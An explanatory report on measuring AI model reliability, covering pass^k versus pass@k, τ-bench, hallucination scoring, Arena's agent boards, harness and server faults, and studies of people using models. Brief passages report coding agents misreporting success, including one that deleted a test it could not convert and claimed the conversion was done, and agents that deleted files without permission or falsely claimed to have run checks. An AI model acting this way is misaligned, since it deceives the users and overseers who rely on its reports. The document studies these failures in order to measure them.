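When a model tries the same task *k* times, pass@k is the chance that at least one try succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. With a single try, both equal the ordinary average score.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of its tries at every task, and the tries are independent. Then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 43%

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ = nearly 100%

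Which measure matters more depends on whether someone can recognise a success. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can run a model eight times and keep a version that passes, but a shop that uses a model to handle refunds has to get each one right the first time.

The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally risky. If failures cluster in certain tasks, the same 90% average can give very different results:

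| Where the 90% average comes from | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds on 90% of tries | 43% | nearly 100% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed on 80% of tries | 58% | nearly 100% |
| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 90% | 90% |

If p_t is the success rate on task *t*, then

pass^k = average over tasks of (p_t)^k

The chance of succeeding on all *k* attempts, averaged across tasks, is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power *k*, so 43% is the worst case for a model with a 90% average when *k* is 8. The model in the last row is also easier to use, because a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

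A model with a lower average can be more dependable if its failures are concentrated on the same tasks. Suppose model A has an 80% chance of succeeding on each try at any task, while model B always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails the rest. A leads the benchmark by ten points. But if each task is tried five times, A succeeds every time on only about 33% of tasks, compared with 70% for B.

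Published averages can't rule out such a reversal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 117 of 198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it could have passed 39 of the 66 jobs on all three attempts, or none of them. Its pass^3 could therefore be anything from 0% to 59%. Artificial Analysis could calculate the exact figure from the results it already has.

### What repeated runs showed

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents. The model talks to a customer played by another AI model, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules. It passes if the database ends up in the one correct state and its messages contain the required information. The customer's wording varies from run to run, as it would with real people.

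If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the researchers estimate the two measures as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, so the first formula gives the share of possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%.

GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. That drop would worry a company thinking of using it. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks far more dependably than others.

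Faulty test questions can also cause clusters of failures, because a model fails every time if the expected answer is wrong. Other researchers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. In December 2026, Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported that MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, and complied at least once in five runs for 68.3% of requests. If every run had carried the same independent 44.2% chance of compliance, the second figure would have been about 95%, so the model must have refused some requests much more dependably than others. But its average compliance rate still understates how many of the requests it would comply with if someone kept trying.

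Some rankings now score models on repeated success. In April, the data company Toloka (2026) ranked ten models across seven kinds of business work by pass^5, which counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds in all five attempts. It found that the best model depended on the industry.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University divided reliability into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them with 12 metrics.

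| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Success still varied from run to run in all models |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and changed data formats | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many remained sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Asking the model how confident it was after each task | Confidence matched average success better in recent models, but on one benchmark it was no better at separating successes from failures |
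| Safety | An AI judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

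Reliability rose far less than accuracy over those two years, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers reported safety separately because a rare but disastrous action would barely change an average.

The models handled technical failures surprisingly well, given how much a change of wording could affect them. For example, an agent might recover when a database stops responding but treat "end my plan" differently from "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. They also cite a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues for the point that a highly capable system can be unreliable.

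The slow rise in the reliability score doesn't mean that users saw equally slow progress. The researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so a model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. Their formula is

consistency = average over tasks of (2p_t − 1)²

A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task gets the same consistency score, 0.64, as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Improving from 10% to 90% would leave that score unchanged, although the chance of five successes in a row would rise from one in 100,000 to 59%. For someone choosing a model, pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, is more useful. The study found a large gap between pass^k and pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, which means that models often failed at tasks they had shown they could do.

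The results come from two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and the 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The results also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6, so they can't show whether the latest models have caught up.

How much reliability a user needs depends on whether anyone checks the work. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can still save a programmer a lot of time, because the programmer reviews its changes. An agent that issues refunds unsupervised and fails at the same rate gives one customer in ten the wrong result.

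### When a request arrives in pieces

Most benchmarks give the model everything it needs in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues tested what happens when the same information arrives gradually. They split existing benchmark tasks, including school mathematics problems, into "shards". The first shard of each task gave the general question, and each later shard added one detail or condition. For example, a user might first ask how long a job will take, and only then mention how many people will share it.

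Models did worse when a request came in pieces, even though the pieces added up to the original task. They evidently had the skill the benchmark measured but used it less dependably in conversation.

One likely cause is that a model fills in missing details too early and then builds on its guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) shows that models still make such guesses. Some of its questions left out what they referred to. When models answered these anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed. The study doesn't show whether a model keeps building on its guess or recovers once the user supplies the missing detail.

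In a June 2026 description of its agent leaderboard, Arena reported that most users begin by handing the agent a whole job, then take back control after seeing the first result. In around 32% of recent sessions, the model had at least 128,000 tokens to read by the final turn. Arena's early text votes came mostly from very short conversations, so they were very little evidence of how models behave in sessions like these.

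### Why guessing pays

On most benchmarks, a model that is unsure of an answer scores better if it guesses than if it admits uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing hard exam questions. They argue that hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, persist partly because training and testing reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists major benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

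Suppose a model can correctly answer 40 of 100 questions without guessing, and would get a fifth of the other 60 right by guessing. It scores 40 if it responds "I don't know" to those 60 and 52 if it guesses, but guessing also produces 48 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model with a chance *p* of being right should expect

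score from answering = p − λ(1 − p)

If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A one-point penalty sets this threshold at 50%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. With a one-point penalty, the model in the example would score 4 by guessing and 40 by saying it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. Adding a separate hallucination test would leave the old incentive in place, since developers would still gain more from models that guess on the other tests.

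### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used the one-point penalty. The benchmark, made for Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another AI model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

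The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark appeared, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The benchmark also reports

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so a model that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 1% of its answers were wrong.

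The published rates make it possible to work out how many answers were wrong in total:

| Model in 2025 | Correct | Hallucination rate | Incorrect, share of all questions | Correct, share of correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of these three and gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. But it also gave far fewer correct answers, so its answers were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's. The hallucination rate is useful for finding a model that declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer, but the last column is the better guide to whether to believe the answers a model does give.

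OpenAI's models have since improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest setting, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it didn't achieve the lower rate merely by declining questions it could have answered. Together, the two changes cut the number of wrong answers roughly in half. But when Astra didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time, despite instructions to decline if unsure.

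### What a voter can see

One reply can't show whether a model is consistent. If one model succeeds on 90% of its tries at every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, a voter who sees each task once would give them the same score on average, even if the voter recognised every mistake.

A regular user learns more about a model's reliability than someone who tries it once. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks and another in 2%. After one task, most people will have seen no failure from either. After 20 independent tasks, 88% of the first model's users will have seen at least one, compared with 33% of the second model's. That assumes they notice the mistakes, which is harder when the task is to find a fact they don't already know.

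The wording of a reply is a weak sign of whether it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models used a hedge, such as "I think" or "probably", in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been misled often.

In July 2026, Arena tried to measure what its voters miss by introducing an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Software extracts claims that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the chance that each is true. The reply with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and these results have a default weight of 25% alongside the votes. A model that makes no claims isn't penalized in the factual part, but it should still lose votes if its replies are unhelpful.

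Arena had labelled more than two million claims. On the text board, replies averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of all claims were true. If errors were independent, only about half of replies with five claims would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster, so more replies would be free of mistakes, but the averages still imply about two false claims for every three replies.

Factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with votes. As Arena gave accuracy more weight, most top models lost points. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's newest ones were more factual.

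This may be part of why OpenAI's models do better on tests than on the text board, since voters can't reward accuracy they don't notice. But the July results cover an earlier generation of models, so they can't by themselves explain Gemini 4's lead over GPT-6. They also depend on AI fact-checkers, which can make mistakes.

### What Arena's agent board measures instead

Agent Arena assigns models to users' sessions at random, so differences in results should come from the models and not from who chose them. For each signal it records, such as a user's approval or an error by the agent,

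effect of a model = average result in its sessions − average result for a typical model

The board launched with five signals, and Arena has since revised some of them.

| Signal at launch | What counted | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | |
| Praise or complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | |
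| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | From 30 September, every turn that Arena can judge counts |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to recover from its own error | From 12 October, failures per command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that didn't exist | |

Both changes corrected measures that didn't account for reliability. Arena explained that under the old steerability rule, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. The old measure for commands also left out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

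Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November is based on task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and the reliability of commands. It no longer lists invented tool calls as a signal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead of it on task completion, 1346 to 1338. Even on real jobs, then, which model is best depends partly on the signal used.

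IT之家 reported confirmed success figures of 22.91% for Fable 5.2 and 19.02% for Gemini 4 Neon on the overall agent board. Arena's method compares each model with a baseline, so these are probably gains over a typical model, not evidence that Fable fails more than three quarters of its jobs.

A user's approval can also be mistaken. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. At that rate, a programmer who runs five sessions a day would encounter severe misreporting about once every two working weeks, and might not notice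 it until it caused a problem.

Arena (2026) launched a separate Alignment Index in October to catch failures that users miss. It compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions on failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. Newer generations generally did better, but even leading models had such failures.

Agent Arena's main signals are still averages across different people's jobs, so two models can get the same score even if one fails unpredictably and the other fails only at certain kinds of work. To tell them apart, Arena would have to give each model the same job several times, as it did with dangerous requests for its safety ranking.

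## How the same model becomes a different product

Repeating a job shows how much the results vary, but some of the variation comes from outside the model. A company's software adds standing instructions and sets how long the model reasons. It may also choose which model answers and which files and earlier messages that model can see. The company's servers sometimes run a compressed copy of the model. Benchmark testers usually bypass much of this by calling the model through the programming interface (API) that companies sell to developers, with their own settings.

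### How long the model reasons

Most leading models write out private reasoning before they reply, and an effort setting controls how much. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists six effort levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max". It also lists a separate "pro" mode and three options for how much earlier reasoning the model keeps, so one model name covers 36 nominal combinations of settings.

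Changing a model's reasoning effort can raise its score as much as releasing a new version. On the Intelligence Index, raising GPT-6 Astra from medium to its highest effort adds five points, about as much as the later GPT-6.2 Astra added. Arena's voters seem to notice effort less. The "High" entry for Claude Opus 4.6 led the model's other entry by only seven Arena points, perhaps because short everyday prompts need little reasoning.

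On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had found medium slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high as the default.

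The amount of reasoning can vary even when the setting is fixed. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own amount of reasoning for each task since February.

### Which model answers

Some products also choose between models. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. The router failed for part of a day, and Sam Altman said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Anyone testing the reasoning model through the API would have missed the failure. Claude Fable's safety fallback is another form of routing.

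### One model, two harnesses

Changing the harness can triple a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It scores models on how efficiently they use their moves compared with people. Its official harness is kept plain to make comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings changed. With the changed settings, it also wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

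The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises a long session so that the model can continue from the summary. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of these changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

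ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use both settings, so the 38.3% score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers get. It is less useful for comparing companies, because OpenAI chose settings that suit its own model. Rivals' scores might also have risen with equivalent settings, but OpenAI gives no such scores.

Developers can misconfigure their own tests too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, to correct a configuration error.

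### How much the model can keep in view

Compaction is better than deleting the start of a session, but it still loses information. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that a summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, Astra can keep notes to preserve such details.

The smaller a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the sooner a session needs summarising. In mid-July 2026 OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol's window in Codex from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Codex reserves 5% of the window, so users had 258,400 tokens available instead of 353,400. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the larger window had used up subscribers' allowances faster than intended, and that the company would work to restore it.

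After the cut to Codex's context window, subscribers complained that it lost track of requirements they had given earlier in long jobs. A benchmark task short enough to fit in the smaller window would have given the same result before and after the cut.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The lower effort setting was one of three changes that Anthropic blamed for a wave of complaints about Claude Code:

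| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March–7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | The tool felt less intelligent |
| 26 March–10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| 16–20 April | New standing instructions limited the length of replies | Worse code |

The bug affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back, to save time and money. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. ARC-AGI-3's official harness did much the same thing by design.

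Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or its staff's everyday use. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, including some that Anthropic used to test the public version.

The instructions limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Many users would welcome shorter replies, but asking for them had made the model worse at programming.

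None of the three changes affected the API, so a benchmark that called Opus 4.6 directly could have given the same score throughout March and April while Claude Code's users were getting worse results. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not to blame.

### Faults on the servers

Faults can also arise in the machines that run a model, and these do affect the API. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

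One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one person could get poor replies for a whole session while a colleague got none.

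Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who wrote in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of a reply, and a programmer might get an obvious syntax error. The last fault came from a shortcut for finding the most probable next token, which sometimes dropped that token. Whether this happened depended on factors such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

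Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The early routing fault was hard to find because it affected only 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average score could have dropped by only 0.8 points, and a test with 66 jobs has a margin of error roughly ten times as large.

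The result also depended on where someone ran the test. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator using Google's service would almost certainly have missed it.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The post-mortem supports this for these incidents because it traces each one to a specific error, but outsiders can't check the general claim. Other incidents were shorter. Willison (2025) noted an earlier fault that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. In *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Editor J (2026) reported that Sottiaux acknowledged two bugs that degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over 48 hours in May.

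Companies keep changing this software because small savings add up across millions of users. OpenAI cut the cost of running its models by 20%, partly with low-level code that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and invested in tools to check that the code was correct.

### Checking which model a service runs

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can save money by storing the parameters less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at four bits, so the smaller version needs fewer chips. The lower precision can change the model's replies, and companies may not tell their customers they are using it.

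In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a way for customers to check. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then compares the two sets of replies:

difference = average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the reference replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

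A simple way to measure similarity is to count the positions at which two replies have the same character. If two sets of replies come from the same model, the difference between the sets should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance could produce, the customer shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.

With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. In summer 2024, it found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave replies that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. The test doesn't measure whether the different replies were worse.

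Testing whether a service has changed a model requires a reference copy of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can run Llama, but only OpenAI and its partners can run GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can compare a closed model's replies only with its earlier ones, and a difference might come from an announced update.

Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. If a service swaps the model on a fraction *f* of requests, the difference shrinks to f² of its full size, and the number of replies needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/f². Detecting a swap on 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many replies as detecting a complete swap. At 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing fault, it would take more than 15,000 times as many.

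In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on text are poor at detecting evasions such as compressed models and random substitution. The probabilities a model gives to each token are stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

### When users say a model got worse

In September 2026, less than two weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, praise for the model gave way to complaints that it had become less intelligent. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reported that Chinese-speaking users seemed worst affected, and that many believed ChatGPT was sending them to a weaker model. It suggested a shortage of computing power or a deliberate limit as the cause, but offered no evidence for either. Some users said an app update on 15 September had helped a little.

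Users tested their suspicion on a web page that set Astra three random challenges. Models tend to favour certain numbers when making up "random" ones, and the page used these patterns to guess which model had replied. The idea is sound, but three challenges provide little evidence, and the report gives no error rate. If the page wrongly flagged one genuine session in 20, a thousand people testing the real Astra would get about 50 false alarms, which are the results people post.

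Complaints vary in how easily others can check them. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected reactions to Claude Fable 5.1 from the forum Hacker News. The user quoted in the title planned to go back to Fable 5 but wondered whether it was just a bad day. Another reported that the model searched its test results for the word "PASS" and so missed four tests that had failed, a fault that seemed to have begun with Opus 4.8. Anyone with both versions could try to reproduce that fault. The site warns that launch-week discussions attract annoyed users.

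Vague complaints can be worth investigating. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) explains that the company assigned some of its best engineers to look into reports that Codex had got worse, although neither its staff's use nor its main product metrics showed a problem.

### The 2023 dispute about GPT-4

A drop in measured performance may also reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. AI Scroll's *Smart Only at Launch?* still presents these figures as academic proof of decline.

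Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero, although neither can recognise a prime. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running when the researchers executed the whole reply. A person using ChatGPT would have copied the code without the marks.

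Chen and colleagues later repeated the number test with as many composite numbers as primes. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might have recovered the skill, but a company whose software sent the old prompt automatically would still have received worse answers.

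### Real decline or higher expectations?

Users can think a model has gotten worse when it hasn't changed. If a model succeeds on 70% of tasks, about 17% of new users will see it succeed on all of their first five. Those users are likely to be its biggest admirers, but on their next five tasks it will succeed an average of 3.5 times. People also give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, so it may fail more often without getting worse.

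Repeating the original tasks removes both effects. Someone could save a set of prompts and replies at launch, run the prompts again a month later in the same app with the same settings, and ask people to choose between the old and new replies without seeing the dates. But small changes take many attempts to detect. If the attempts are independent, it takes around 2,900 at each date to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%.

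Comparing groups of users can also help distinguish a server fault from higher expectations. If a fault is the cause, complaints should rise among customers whose requests go through the faulty servers and stay level among those using the same model elsewhere. Higher expectations should increase complaints in both groups.

Timing is weaker evidence when users know about a change, because an announcement can make people look for faults and news of a fix can reassure them. Anthropic told Claude Code users about the lower effort setting, so suggestion may explain some of the complaints that followed. But suggestion can't explain a rise in forgetfulness after 26 March, because nobody knew then about the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning.

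## What happens when people do real tasks with the model

People who feel that a model has got worse, or that it saves them time, can be mistaken. To check more directly, researchers have given tasks to programmers, office workers and members of the public judging medical symptoms, let some of them use a model, and measured how well or how fast they finished. Models with better test scores often helped people more, but usually by much less than one would expect from the scores. People's preferences were often a worse guide than test scores to how much a model helped.

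### Programmers and the code they accepted

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI. Everyone else had a model that either completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models included two sizes of Meta's CodeLlama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, listed here in order of their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems:

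| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People without AI took about 400 seconds per task, so the two better models saved a useful amount of time. Only GPT-3.5's saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

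The time saved did not grow in proportion to the benchmark scores. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B model on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later, was not a significant improvement on GPT-3.5.

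The type of task mattered too. With AI help, people spent about a quarter less time reorganising data but 11% more time on algorithm problems, which came from the HumanEval benchmark. Evidently, a model can solve many of a benchmark's problems without helping people solve the same kind of problem faster.

The programmers' preferences were a poor guide to their speed. They accepted CodeLlama 34B's suggestions least often and rated it least helpful, yet they finished sooner with it than with the 7B model. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five. Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted code was still in the file up to a minute later. By that measure CodeLlama 34B did better than the 7B model, in line with the time it saved. Programmers accept a suggestion on a first reaction, as people do when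 they vote on Arena, but if they keep it, it was usually useful.

### How conversation shrinks a lead

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering mathematics, physics and moral judgement, into conversations between people and chatbots. For their main study, they recruited 650 online workers, who answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which model they had. The workers could ask the chatbot whatever they liked and earned a small bonus for each right answer.

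When the researchers gave the models the full questions, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the lead shrank to nine points if they went straight to the chatbot, and to five if they tried the question themselves first.

Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user passing on the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always got it right on its own. In 43%, GPT-4o gave no clear answer, in 21% it gave a wrong one, and in the other 36% it gave the right answer but the user submitted something else. Most of these users had first asked a different question from the one in the test, often leaving out information the model needed.

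People also corrected the models' mistakes. Llama's users did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes for people to correct, and its users did better than the model alone on 15% of questions and worse on 57%. When people had already answered a question alone, working with a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong.

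A simple equation shows how a lead can shrink:

P(person is right) = a·b + (1 − a)·c

Here *a* is the chance that the model gives the right answer during the conversation, *b* is the chance that the person then accepts it, and *c* is the chance that the person finds the answer when the model doesn't give it. If *b* and *c* are the same for two models, the difference in how often people end up with the right answer is the difference in *a* multiplied by (*b* − *c*). Suppose people accept right answers 85% of the time and find the answer themselves 45% of the time when the model fails. A 25-point lead in *a* then shrinks to ten points, and a five-point lead shrinks to two, which most users would not notice.

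The format of the benchmark also matters. Scores on tests that required the model to answer with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, differed from people's actual results by an average of 21 points. Letting the model answer in its own words cut the average difference to 10 points.

### Medical scenarios

In a study of medical advice, far more of a model's ability was lost when people used it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read a description of a patient's symptoms written under doctors' direction, then decided what care the patient needed and named the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

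The table shows how often each model, and each model's users, identified at least one relevant condition:

| Model | Model alone, given the full description | Model, in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Command R+ performed worst when the models were tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although its lead there was small enough to be chance. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbot users chose the right level of care no more often than the control group.

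The first problem arose when people described the symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

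The second loss was at least as large. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained trusting a suggestion by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The experiments on sycophancy found that people can also trust a reply more because it takes their side.

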